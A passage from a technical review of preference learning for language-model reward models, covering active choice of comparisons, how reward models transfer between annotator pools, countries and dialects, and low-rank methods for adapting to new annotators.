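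Some selection rules choose odd items to label. In Melikidze and colleagues' study, the method that picked the most uncertain outcome often chose answers from small, old models, which were hard to predict because they were usually poor but occasionally good. Finding out which of two weak answers was better did little for fine-tuning, and the resulting model improved by only 1.6 points. Removing unclear or broken items from the pool before selection would help, although a strict filter could also remove the unusual questions on which a system most needs labels.

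Active methods also have settings to choose, such as how much weight to give uncertainty. Melikidze and colleagues tried a range of values for each method and found that the best ones differed between fine-tuning and reward modelling. They could do this because the judge had scored all thirty answers to every prompt in advance. A project that pays people for labels would need new ones for each setting it tried, and these could easily cancel out the saving in labels.

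### Where choosing has helped

Choosing the questions has shown the clearest gains when the options in the pool differ widely and when the annotators' labels follow one stable set of utilities. An AI judge or a simulated annotator meets the second condition by design. A group of people working to the same instructions may come close, but a crowd with different tastes probably won't. Starting with good features or a working reward model also helps, as does updating the model often.

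The selection rule also has to suit the goal. For fine-tuning, pairs with large gaps are worth trying if the candidates come from varied sources. For a reward model, it seems better to choose pairs whose winner is uncertain but whose candidates annotators can still tell apart. Either way, the saving on labels has to cover the cost of generating and scoring the candidates, which is easiest when each label is expensive.

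A project can test this on its own annotators by choosing half of its early comparisons at random and half actively, training a reward model on each half, and comparing the two models on a separate random set of labelled pairs. If the models disagree on 20% of 1,000 test pairs, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so a gain of five points would be clear. At the same rate of disagreement, confirming a gain of one point would take about 8,000 pairs, which may be more labels than active choice would save. The random half also stays useful if the project later changes its language model, since *ActiveDPO* found that different language models need different data.

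## Does what is learned from one pool of annotators hold for another?

Developers usually hire a few dozen or a few thousand annotators, train a reward model on their choices and then apply it to everyone who uses the finished system. Whether this works depends on how the users differ from the annotators, because some differences do much more harm than others.

### Four ways in which pools can differ

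Annotators in a new pool may be more or less consistent than those in the old one, meaning they have a different β. They may want different things, and so have different utilities. They may judge different items, such as longer answers or questions about other subjects. They may also follow different instructions. The same person can pick one answer when asked which is more helpful and the other when asked which is less harmful.

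Suppose the original pool gives answers A, B and C utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and has a β of 1. A noisier pool has the same utilities but a β of 0.5. Another pool is as consistent as the original but has different values, with utilities of 1, 2 and 0. The last column shows how often the original pool's ranking predicts a label correctly if all three pairs are equally common:

| Pool | A over B | B over C | A over C | Labels that the ranking A, B, C predicts |
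|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73% | 73% | 88% | 78% |
| Noisier | 62% | 62% | 73% | 66% |
| Different values | 27% | 88% | 73% | 63% |

A Bradley-Terry model with β fixed at 1 would fit the noisier pool's labels with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0. Every gap is half as large, but the order is unchanged, so a system that picks the highest-scoring answer would still pick A. The pool with different values ranks B first, and no rescaling of the utilities can turn one ranking into the other.

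The drop in accuracy hardly distinguishes the two cases, since 66% and 63% are so close. Training a model on the new pool's own labels would distinguish them, because that model's accuracy could not exceed 66% on the noisier pool but would reach 78% on the pool with different values.

Harder items cause the same drop in accuracy. If the original annotators judged pairs with utility gaps half as large, their own ranking would predict only 66% of their labels, because their choices depend on β multiplied by the gap. Lower accuracy on a new pool is therefore poor evidence about its annotators unless both pools judged the same pairs.

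### New annotators, same items and instructions

The best-known test comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed users' instructions. The researchers split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups' labels and tested them on the fifth, rotating the groups and repeating each run with three random seeds. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by annotators in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the held-out group.

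A loss of 2.8 percentage points is small, but this was an easy test of transfer. OpenAI had hired about 40 contractors who did well on a screening test of their ability to spot harmful answers and their sensitivity to the preferences of different groups. They all received the same training and detailed instructions, and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. The prompts also came from the same sources. The test therefore shows what happens when the individual annotators change but little else does.

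The researchers also hired annotators from the same vendors without screening them, and used none of their labels for training. These annotators still clearly preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of its predecessor, GPT-3. That is encouraging, but the difference in quality was so large that annotators in the main evaluation chose the largest InstructGPT model over GPT-3 85% of the time. Two pools can agree on such an obvious comparison and still disagree about many closer ones. The customers who wrote most of the prompts judged none of the answers, and the paper acknowledges that annotators may have misread what those customers wanted.

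*Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports a similar result. Across its training data, annotators agreed with the researchers an estimated 73% of the time and with one another 72% of the time, so they disagreed with the researchers no more often than with each other. But the researchers had worked closely with the annotators throughout the project, which would tend to make their standards more alike.

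### Experts and crowd workers

Experts and crowd workers differ more, and MultiPref is well designed for comparing them. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it has 227 annotators, and each of its 10,461 pairs has two labels from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowd workers. Both groups judged the same answers, so a difference between their labels can't come from the items.

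When experts and crowd workers label the same pairs, the agreement rates within each group and between the groups can help separate noise from differences in values. If two annotators share the same values and err independently, twice their agreement rate minus one equals the product of their edges, where an annotator's edge is the share of labels they get right minus the share they get wrong. Suppose experts agree with each other 80% of the time and crowd workers 65%, which gives products of 0.6 and 0.3. If the two groups differ only in noise, the product for an expert and a crowd worker should be √(0.6 × 0.3) ≈ 0.42, which corresponds to 71% agreement. If they agreed only 60% of the time, noise alone would be an unlikely explanation. The groups might want different things, although agreement would also fall somewhat if they found different pairs difficult. Ten thousand pairs are enough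 to measure each rate to within about one percentage point.

Analyses of MultiPref have often mixed labels from crowd workers and experts. Zhang and colleagues treated all four labels alike when they found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs. *ResponseRank* draws one of the four labels at random for training and tests its models against the majority of all four. This suits its purpose of learning how strong each preference is, but it can't show whether a reward model trained on crowd labels would satisfy experts.

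Some evidence comes from *PrefGen* (2025), a method that generates images to suit a person's taste. Experts compared its images with those of rival methods, and 50 crowd workers then repeated the study, making 900 comparisons. Both groups preferred PrefGen, but the crowd workers did so by wider margins, choosing it 97% of the time against one rival and over 88% of the time against the others.

If the two groups cared about the same qualities, the wider margins would imply that the crowd had the higher β. The developers suggest instead that crowd workers rely more on obvious features such as colour and style. Both explanations fit the results, but only the first would leave a reward model's ranking of all other images unchanged. The developers were also testing their own method, on comparisons that it won easily.

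### Countries and social groups

The PRISM dataset, used in several earlier examples, covers a much wider range of people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 participants born in 75 countries, who chatted with 21 language models and scored the answers. The researchers gave participants no guidelines on what makes an answer good, so shared instructions did not push them towards one standard.

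But PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, and some groups raised certain topics more often than others. If a reward model trained on British participants did worse on American ones, the cause could be that the two groups held different values or that they asked different questions. Self-written prompts show how pools differ in natural use, but they make it hard to tell why a model fails to transfer.

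In a survey completed before the conversations, participants used a scale from 0 to 100 to rate the importance of factual, fluent and helpful answers, giving averages of 86 to 89 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. They disagreed much more about the importance of a model's alignment with values, which they rated at 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26. A reward model for factual accuracy should therefore be more likely to transfer than one for value-laden topics. However, a developer couldn't rely on such a survey to predict a new pool's choices, because Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between what people said they wanted in the survey and the reasons they gave for their choices after a conversation.

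Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, solved the problem of differing items by drawing everyone's items from the same set. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, professionally translated where necessary, and chose one of four answers to each. The researchers prepared three of the answers by hand, one at each end of a scale of values and one in the middle, and a language model wrote the fourth. Most of the prompts concerned two scales from international research on values, one running from traditional to secular and the other from an emphasis on economic and physical security to one on individual autonomy.

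In all five countries, people's average choices centred on the balanced answers but spread widely in every direction. A reward model could therefore fit a country's average and still mispredict many residents' preferences, so nationality is a crude way to define a pool.

Some of the spread is noise. If the prompts divide evenly between the two scales, each person's score on each scale comes from about seven choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, someone who picked at random among the three prepared answers would score more than 0.2 from the middle about a quarter of the time. The survey is still better evidence of differences in values than a comparison between datasets, because everyone saw the same answers and instructions.

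Existing reward models also match some groups' opinions better than others. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models on 493 questions from American opinion surveys. It converted each model's scores for the possible answers into percentages and compared them with how 60 demographic groups had answered. Ranking the groups by how closely each model matched them produced similar orders across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.30 for ethnic groups. The models' scores were closest to the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education.

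The absolute level of agreement depended more on the reward model than on the group. On PRISM, agreement with all participants together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across the seven models, where 1 is a perfect match. Part of that range may be due to the scale of the models' scores. Elle's formula converts scores of 1 and 0 for two answers to 73% and 27%, but scores of 10 and 0 to almost 100% and 0%, although the ranking is identical. A model whose scores differ little will produce nearly even percentages, which are closest to those of groups whose members are evenly divided. If several of the models score answers this way, that alone would make them rank the groups similarly.

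Elle's results show whose survey answers the models resemble, but the models differ in much more than who labelled their training data, so we can't infer from these results what would happen if a developer replaced one pool of annotators with another.

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, July 2026) comes closer to this question. The researchers trained 25 reward models on different random selections of users from the same dataset. Each user's comparisons were in the training data for 20 of the models, so the researchers could compare a model's predictions for users it had trained on with its predictions for users it had not. They then looked for features of the users and answers that were associated with a large difference between the two.

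One of their datasets was Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected alongside their survey. Reward models were much worse at predicting the choices of people with at most a secondary education when those people were missing from the training data. These users didn't differ from the others in their command of English or the topics they discussed. But almost all had joined in a second wave of recruitment, meant to include more people with less formal education.

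Verhoeven and colleagues describe this as memorising an artefact of how the dataset was built, but it may also be an ordinary difference between annotators. Education and recruitment wave overlap almost completely, so we can't tell from the data whether these people wanted different things, answered less consistently or took part under slightly different conditions. Whatever the cause, a test on randomly held-out users would partly hide the problem, because other members of the same wave would remain in the training data.

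### When the items change

Reward models can also fail on new data when the annotators haven't changed. Verhoeven and colleagues found an example in PRISM, where several of the 21 language models answer each opening prompt. The identity of the language model behind each answer was one of the features most closely related to whether a reward model predicted a choice correctly. The reward models gave higher scores to answers in the style of generally popular language models. They did much worse when a held-out user preferred an answer from a less popular one, and their performance also dropped when the same language model had written both answers.

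A model's style is a helpful clue within PRISM because the popular models often wrote the better answer, but it doesn't help a developer choose between two answers from the same new model. Verhoeven and colleagues warn that their analysis finds associations, not causes, and each user was absent from only five training runs. They repeated a smaller version of the experiment with a larger reward model and reached the same conclusions.

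Length is a simpler clue of this kind. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024) tested a rule that uses only the lengths of two answers to guess which one people preferred. The rule was right almost 70% of the time on one dataset but about 52% of the time on the dialogue comparisons collected by Bai and colleagues. A reward model that learned to rely on length from the first dataset would gain little from it on the second. We can't tell from the two accuracies whether the second dataset's annotators cared less about length or whether its longer answers contained less of what they wanted.

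*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used grammar and spelling rules to convert the prompts and answers in 1,843 RewardBench comparisons from what it calls White Mainstream English into African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. The labels stayed the same. All 17 reward models tested were less accurate on the converted text, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

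These results concern the style of the text, because no speakers of African American Language labelled the converted answers. The conversion may also explain part of the drop. Linguistics students who speak the variety rated text from one of the conversion tools 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs of texts in which people had written both versions. On the machine-converted answers, all 17 reward models gave higher scores to the mainstream version. On the human-written pairs, six models scored the mainstream version significantly higher and nine scored the African American Language version higher. Most of the human-written texts were social media posts, not answers to prompts, which makes them an unusual test for a reward model, but the mixed result suggests that awkward conversion accounts for some of the apparent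 preference for mainstream English. The loss of accuracy matters either way, because users who write in a style missing from the training data may get worse answers.

### When everything changes at once

Tests that train on one public dataset and evaluate on another usually change the annotators, items and instructions together. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, ran a large set of such tests with three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The table shows the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model trained on each helpfulness dataset's original labels:

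| Training data | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

A model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 18 points lower on Anthropic Helpful, the helpfulness part of Bai and colleagues' data, than on HelpSteer3. But even a model trained on Anthropic Helpful scored only 72.6% there, so about 12 points is a fairer estimate of the loss from training on different data.

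The labelling procedures alone could account for some of this. In Bai and colleagues' project, an annotator chose between two answers. In UltraFeedback, the annotator was GPT-4. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collected graded preferences from several annotators, removed every pair for which at least one annotator considered neither answer valid, and kept the three labels that agreed most. If three of five annotators slightly preferred one answer and two slightly preferred the other, this filter would keep only the three matching labels and remove the disagreement from the data.

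The items differ just as much. Prompts average 565 tokens, or word fragments, in HelpSteer3 and 162 in Anthropic Helpful, while preferred answers average 389 and 56. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't separate these causes. A cleaner test would have HelpSteer3's annotators relabel a sample of Anthropic's pairs twice, once under HelpSteer3's instructions and once under Anthropic's.

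Changing the training data lowered scores by an average of 5.2 points across all six datasets and two families of models, with average drops of about 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. On one harmlessness dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, models trained on either of the other two datasets scored 3 to 7 points higher than models trained on its own labels, so labels from the target pool are not always the best ones to train on.

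Le and colleagues mainly studied weak-to-strong learning, in which a small model labels the data for a larger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on half of each dataset's original labels, had it label the other half, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on those new labels. Earlier studies had found that the larger model can outperform the smaller one. Le and colleagues asked whether this still holds on another dataset.

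They conclude that gains on the source data often fail to carry over, and some of their results support this. For example, a Qwen model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with a variant of the method beat its teacher by 1.2 points on that dataset but scored 0.4 points below the teacher on Anthropic Harmless. Gains from the plain version of the method carried over better than the conclusion suggests. Its students beat their teachers in 22 of 24 tests on other datasets, by an average of 2.4 points, compared with 1.2 points on the source data.

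The level of accuracy did not carry over. After plain weak-to-strong training on HelpSteer3, the Llama student scored 75.7% on that dataset and 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, only slightly better than guessing. That was still higher than its teacher's 53.0% on the same dataset.

Changing the dataset accounted for 5.2 points of the average loss on other datasets, and replacing the original labels with the small model's weak labels added only 1.15. Le and colleagues reduced the added loss to 0.23 points by penalising the larger model when its internal representations moved too far from those it had before training, but the 5.2 points remained. A developer in this position would gain more from data that resembles the system's eventual use than from more accurate labels on the original data.

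### Do reliability estimates carry over?

A project team may want to reuse what it knows about its annotators, for example by sending medical questions to people who did well on legal ones. Accuracy is a poor measure to carry over because it can change with the utility gap between the options even when the annotators behave the same way. An annotator with a β of 1 is right 95% of the time on pairs with a utility gap of 3 and 62% of the time on pairs with a gap of 0.5. A learner that still assumed 95% would give the labels on the closer pairs far too much weight.

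The β value could carry over only if the two projects measure utility on the same scale, which labels alone can't establish. Some annotators would have to label items from both projects to connect the two scales. Even then, their β might differ between the two subjects.

Reliability estimates also depend on who else is in the pool, because they reflect how well a person matches the pool as much as how carefully they work. If Ana always picks the shorter answer, Crowd-BT will estimate her reliability η as near 0 in a pool where most people prefer long answers, and near 1 in a pool where most prefer short ones.

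The five datasets compared by Xu and colleagues suggest that group differences don't carry over between tasks either. Age was the trait most strongly related to ratings of toxicity, offensiveness and conversations between doctors and patients. For politeness and chatbot safety it was race, although the relationship was weak for safety. The strongest trait differed between politeness and offensiveness even though both sets of ratings came from the same project. A learner that sampled people of all ages because offensiveness ratings varied widely with age could still miss the main differences in politeness ratings, which were by race. These were ratings of single texts, so the results may not apply to comparisons between texts.

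Annotators' individual habits seem to carry over to new items within a task. In four of the test sets, 85% to 92% of the annotators had also rated texts in the training data, and models that used their identities could predict some of their ratings of new texts. These tests didn't compare the same people's ratings across tasks.

Filtering annotators by reliability may be of limited use even within a project. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that excluding the annotators who agreed least with the researchers did not improve the reward model. Those annotators' labels were noisier on average but still contained information, which was lost when they were removed. Excluding annotators because of a reliability estimate from another subject area would be harder to justify.

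### Do chosen comparisons carry over?

An actively chosen dataset reflects the model that chose it. Uncertainty sampling selects pairs for which the current model's predicted preference is close to 50%, but a different model may predict the same pairs with confidence. In *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (2019), Lowell, Lipton and Wallace let one model choose training data for text classification and for labelling words in sentences, then trained another model on that data. The second model did not consistently do better than it would have with randomly chosen data.

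The evidence for preference data is mixed. *ActiveDPO* found that different language models need different data, but in Melikidze and colleagues' experiments, training on pairs chosen by a reward model still benefited a separate language model. Their best rules selected pairs with a large difference in quality, and that difference probably depends less than uncertainty does on which model measures it.

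A harder problem is that the data may not cover the questions that divide a new pool of annotators. Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer an answer that refers to their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes only secular answers, the dataset will contain no comparison between the two, and its labels will not show how much weight annotators give to religious content.

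In practice, the answers shown to annotators often include none that reflects a particular value. Zhang, Milli and colleagues had 21 language models write sets of four answers to everyday prompts. On average, only 15% of the sets gave annotators an answer that leaned towards traditional values to choose, and 30% gave them one that emphasised economic and physical security. They also found that four standard training methods all struggled to make language models favour each of these values using the answers in the PRISM dataset, even though those answers came from 21 models.

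Asking one model to write four answers that represent diverse values worked better. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with an answer that emphasised security rose to 53%. All four training methods then learned the values more successfully. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used this approach to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of over 233,000 comparisons from the same five countries.

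Active learning can reintroduce the gap even when the answers are varied. Suppose 95% of the original pool prefer the secular answer and a new pool is evenly split. If p is the share who prefer the secular answer, p(1 − p) is about 0.05 for the original pool, so a learner will tend to skip such pairs in favour of ones that divide the pool more evenly. For the new pool it is 0.25, which makes the skipped labels about five times as informative as the learner estimated. A learner that selects pairs more efficiently for the original pool will collect fewer of these. If annotators within a pool have different preferences, the learner's choice of pairs also affects which answer the pooled estimates rank first.

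Relabelling the dataset with the new annotators would not add the comparisons it lacks, because they could only answer the questions the learner had already chosen. A developer who expects to serve both pools could set aside part of the budget for random pairs from a varied set of answers. The developer would learn little about the original pool from some of these labels, but the dataset would contain the comparisons on which the new pool is divided.

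## How many labels does it take to adapt to new annotators?

A linear reward model with 3,000 features has 3,000 weights, and most new annotators won't supply enough labels to estimate them from scratch. If people differ mainly in a few respects, such as how much detail they want or how blunt an answer may be, a learner can identify those respects from the original annotators' labels. It then only has to estimate each new annotator's preferences in those respects. Recommender systems use a similar approach to suggest films to someone who has rated only a handful.

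### Shared utilities and personal weights

The usual model writes one annotator's utility for an option x as

U(x) = w₁R₁(x) + w₂R₂(x) + … + w_K R_K(x)

All annotators share the utilities R₁ to R_K, and each annotator has their own weights, w₁ to w_K. Suppose R₁ rewards brevity and gives a short answer 3 and a long one 1, while R₂ rewards detail and gives the short answer 0 and the long one 2. An annotator with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 has a utility of 2.4 for the short answer and 1.2 for the long one, so they pick the short one 77% of the time. An annotator with the weights swapped picks it 23% of the time.

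Statisticians call this a low-rank model, because the huge table of everyone's utility for every option is the product of two much smaller tables. With 3,000 features, K = 5 and 1,000 original annotators, the models compare as follows:

| Model | Numbers to estimate | Extra numbers for a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled utility | 3,000 | 0 |
| A separate utility for each person | 3,000,000 | 3,000 |
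| Five shared utilities | 20,000 | 5 |

Only five numbers have to be estimated for the newcomer, however many features there are. This matters because Liu and colleagues list feature counts from 768 for the smallest GPT-2 to 12,288 for GPT-3. The original annotators still have to supply enough labels to estimate the 15,000 numbers that define the shared utilities.

The simplest case of this model is K = 1, where everyone shares one utility and each person's single weight is their rationality parameter β.

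### Three ways to place a newcomer

The crudest method sorts annotators into groups. The learner starts with a guess at the groups, fits one utility function to each group's labels, and moves each annotator to the group whose function best predicts their choices. It repeats the fitting and moving until nobody changes group. A new annotator joins the group that best predicts their first few labels. PAL, a method from 2024, doesn't assign each person to a single group. It represents a person's ideal point as a mixture of several prototypes, and an answer's utility depends on its distance from that point.

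*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) fits the low-rank model directly. It estimates the shared utilities and all the original annotators' weights together, choosing the values that make the labels most probable and counting each annotator equally, however many labels they gave. For a new annotator, it keeps the shared utilities fixed and fits only that person's weights. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so with five shared utilities there are four numbers to estimate.

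In *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Lee, Sun and Liu (2024) calculate the weights from known traits such as age and education, so a new annotator needs no labels. With 20 traits and 3,000 features, a full model would have 60,000 parameters, one for each combination of trait and feature. A rank-5 model has about 15,100, which the learner fits by adjusting the trait side and the feature side in turn. Their bound on the utility lost by choosing wrong answers scales with the square root of the ratio of parameters to labels, so the low-rank model reaches the same bound with about a quarter of the labels.

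A third approach uses a neural network to infer a profile from a person's past labels. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024), an encoder converts a few of the person's comparisons into a list of numbers, with an uncertainty for each. A reward model takes this profile and an answer, and predicts the answer's utility for that person. Training fits both networks to all the original annotators' labels, with a penalty that keeps the profiles close to a standard distribution. Adding a new annotator requires no further fitting, because the encoder computes their profile directly from their labels.

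Poddar and colleagues tested the method on simulated people who each judged answers by a single quality. With two types of people, one caring about helpfulness and the other about honesty, a version built on GPT-2 correctly predicted 74.8% of choices, compared with 49.8% for a pooled model. With four types, the figures were 61.5% and 53.5%. They had removed the pairs of answers on which everyone agreed, so with two types a pooled model could do little better than guess. The test included only types of people that were in the training data.

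### Accuracy on new people

Bose and colleagues ran a harder comparison, in which half the people in each dataset supplied no training labels for the shared part of the model. The table shows how often each method predicted those people's further choices:

| Data | Labels per new person | Pooled model | LoRe | PAL | Latent profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 71.0% | 59.0% | 58.2% |
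| PersonalLLM, most varied tastes | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 50 | 64.3% | 66.7% | 63.8% | 62.7% |

LoRe halved the pooled model's errors on PersonalLLM, but real annotators are unlikely to suit the method so well. PersonalLLM's annotators are simulated and never make mistakes, and each one's utility is a weighted sum of ten existing reward models' scores, which is the form LoRe assumes.

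The summaries come from Stiennon and colleagues' project, where hired annotators worked to common instructions. There were probably fewer differences in taste to learn, and with 50 labels from each new annotator, LoRe beat the pooled model by only 2.4 points. Some of that gain may reflect the pooled model's shortage of training data rather than differences in taste. Increasing the labels from each original annotator from 100 to 150 raised the pooled model's score from 60.0% to 64.3%, but LoRe's only from 66.2% to 66.7%. The annotators had labelled about 4,000 pairs each on average, and using more of those pairs might have narrowed the gap further.

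Oddly, PRISM shows the largest gain from the fewest labels. Four answers to two-way questions carry at most four bits, enough to separate 16 types of people if nobody ever erred. The pooled model again had too little data, with about 2,500 training labels for 4,096 weights. A simple control would be to give each newcomer somebody else's weights. If accuracy stayed near 71%, the gain would be due to the shared utilities, not the placement. LoRe's accuracy rose steadily on all three datasets as newcomers supplied more labels, which is some evidence that placement did help. PAL and the latent-profile method hardly improved.

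Those two methods show that a good fit to the original annotators doesn't guarantee good predictions for new ones. On PRISM, PAL predicted 70.8% of the choices made by people it had trained on, almost the same as LoRe, but only 59.0% of those made by new people. The latent-profile method's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 58.2%. The latent-profile method had about 2.4 million parameters, whereas LoRe with K = 5 would have about 24,000. Bose and colleagues ran both methods largely with their original settings, and better tuning for such small datasets might have narrowed the difference.

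### Which questions to ask first

With so few labels, the choice of questions for the new annotator matters. Active learning can help by selecting questions on which the shared utilities predict different choices, since the learner no longer has to learn which answers are good in general.

Suppose a newcomer is equally likely to have a brief profile or a detailed one, and the learner can ask one of three questions:

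| Question | Brief profile picks the first option | Detailed profile picks the first option | Average | Expected information about the profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true answer or a false one | 98% | over 99.9% | 99% | 0.01 bits |
| One of two similar jokes | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| A short answer or a long one | 90% | 20% | 55% | 0.40 bits |

Uncertainty sampling would choose the jokes, although the label would give no information about the new annotator. In the first row, the two profiles' utility gaps are 4 and 8, so they differ by 4 units on how much better the true answer is. In the last row, the gaps are 2.2 and −1.4, a difference of only 3.6. The last question is still far better, because the option the annotator is likely to pick depends on which profile fits them.

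If the newcomer picks the short answer, the odds of a brief profile become 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 to 1, a probability of 82%. A second short choice on a similar question raises this to 95%. If the newcomer picks the long answer first instead, the probability of a detailed profile is 89%.

A short introductory set could also include one or two questions with an obvious answer, to catch careless newcomers.

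In simulated control tasks, such as moving to the goal a user prefers, Poddar and colleagues chose the questions expected to give the most information about the user's profile. The system needed half as many queries to perform as well as it did with random questions. They suggest the approach could carry over to language models, but this experiment used simulated users whose labels came from the kinds of preferences the model had already learned.

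People may also fall between profiles, and it then takes more labels to place them. If a newcomer's utility is a mixture of the two, each short-or-long question gives Fisher information of at most 0.25 × 3.6² = 3.24 about the weight on brevity. After four labels, the standard error is at least 0.28. A weight drawn at random between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.29, so an estimate from four labels alone is hardly more precise than a guess. Fifty labels bring the standard error down to about 0.08. With five shared utilities, there are four weights to estimate from the same labels.

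### Grouping users while the system runs

A service that learns from its users can sort them into groups as it goes. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Online Clustering of Dueling Bandits*, combine clusters with a contextual dueling bandit:

1. The learner starts by linking every user to every other user.
2. When a user arrives, it treats everyone linked to them, directly or through other people, as one group, and fits a single set of weights to the group's labels.
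3. It shows the option with the highest estimated utility, and a second option that combines a high estimate with high uncertainty.
4. It updates a separate estimate from that user's own labels, and cuts the link to anyone whose own estimate differs by more than the uncertainty in the two can explain.

If the learner treated N users separately, each would get T/N of the T rounds. The regret bound for each user would be of order κd√(T/N), with d features and κ as before, and summing over users gives κd√(NT). Wang and colleagues prove that once the learner has found the groups, regret is of order κd√(mT), where m is the number of groups. For 200 users in five groups, this is lower than κd√(NT) by a factor of √(200/5), or about 6.

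Finding the groups adds regret that grows only with the logarithm of T but is proportional to the number of users and to 1/γ², where γ is the smallest difference between two groups' weights. Halving γ therefore quadruples this term. With 200 users, 20 features, γ = 1 and the most favourable values for the other quantities, it is about 18 million after a million rounds, leaving out constant factors. The whole bound for separate learners is about 1.1 million at that point, so the theory doesn't show that grouping has reduced regret by then.

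The experiments were more encouraging. With 200 users and 20 features, grouping users led to clearly lower regret than using separate learners, and the advantage was larger with two groups than with five. Grouping also helped on film-rating data. Every experiment had the groups built into the problem, as most tests of clustering do.

Under the linking rule, a user with no labels stays linked to everyone. Because the rule also groups users who are linked only through other people, one such user keeps all the groups merged. The proof avoids this by assuming a fixed set of users who are equally likely to appear in each round. A service that gains users every day would need to leave new users out of the grouping until they had answered a few questions.

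### Adapting without any new labels

Sometimes a developer has text from the new setting but no labels. Wu and Choudhury (2025) propose DIAL for this case in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*. DIAL trains a reward model on the original labels while a second part of the network, the critic, is trained to distinguish the original texts from the new ones using the model's internal features. The model also learns to adjust those features to make the two sets hard to tell apart, so what it learns about good answers from the original texts should also apply to the new ones.

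The table compares DIAL with a reward model trained only on the original labels and with one trained on labels from the new setting. The first three rows show accuracy and the last shows rank correlation with human scores:

| Change of setting | Original labels only | DIAL | Labels from the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Clean text to noisy text | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
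| Ten labelled examples to a full dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Short arguments to full essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

For the language test, Wu and Choudhury machine-translated English Reddit posts into Korean, Thai and Chinese and kept the original labels. The result looks as good as having new labels, but no one in Korea, Thailand or China labelled the posts. In another test, the clean texts were rewritten versions of the noisy ones, and in the third, both sets came from the same dataset. The preferences were therefore the same by design in all three tests. The essay test used two separately scored datasets, and there DIAL closed only about a seventh of the gap. Two simpler methods closed slightly more.

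The theory rests on the same assumption. Wu and Choudhury prove that

error in the new setting ≤ error in the original setting + ½LW

where W measures how far apart the two sets of texts are and L limits how sharply the reward model's score can change between similar texts. Both errors are measured against a single true utility. If two pools judge the same items, W is zero and the bound promises no loss at all, even if the second pool wants the opposite of the first. DIAL can help when the items change, but if the annotators' values change, the developer has to ask them something.

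### Who is still hard to place

Using an annotator's known traits requires no new labels, but how well those traits predict individual ratings varies. In Xu and colleagues' toxicity data, a model that combined annotators' demographics with their identities had the lowest error in every demographic group. That dataset also had the smallest overlap between training and test annotators, at 40%. On chatbot safety, where demographics had little to do with the ratings, the same model did worse than a fine-tuned language model. Neither test measured performance separately for annotators who were absent from the training data.

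Traits may work best as a starting estimate that labels can override. If 70% of a newcomer's age group has a brief profile, the learner can start with a 70% chance that the newcomer has one, instead of 50%. If the newcomer then chose the long answer in the earlier example, that chance would fall to 23%, so the answer to one well-chosen question would outweigh the evidence from age.

One label can also mislead. Suppose an annotator whose profile favors detailed answers carelessly flips 20% of their labels. They will pick the short answer 32% of the time, and will do so twice in a row 10% of the time. After two such labels, a learner that doesn't allow for flips would be 95% sure of the wrong profile, and would give them answers they like less than the pooled model's. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reduces this risk by letting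 a profile affect predictions less when the evidence for it is uncertain. Mixing in the pooled estimate until enough labels arrive would have a similar effect.

More labels don't help with a new annotator whose preferences fall outside the range of the original pool. If none of the original annotators cared whether an answer mentioned religion, no shared utility will reward it, so no set of weights can express a newcomer's preference for it. The learner will attribute the newcomer's choices to noise or to some other feature, such as length. Lee and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model trained on college students' preferences and then used with young children. Their method could in principle adjust for age, but its guarantee requires traits such as age to vary in the training data. If all the annotators are about 20, their labels can't show how preferences change with age, so the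 method has no basis for predicting a five-year-old's preferences.

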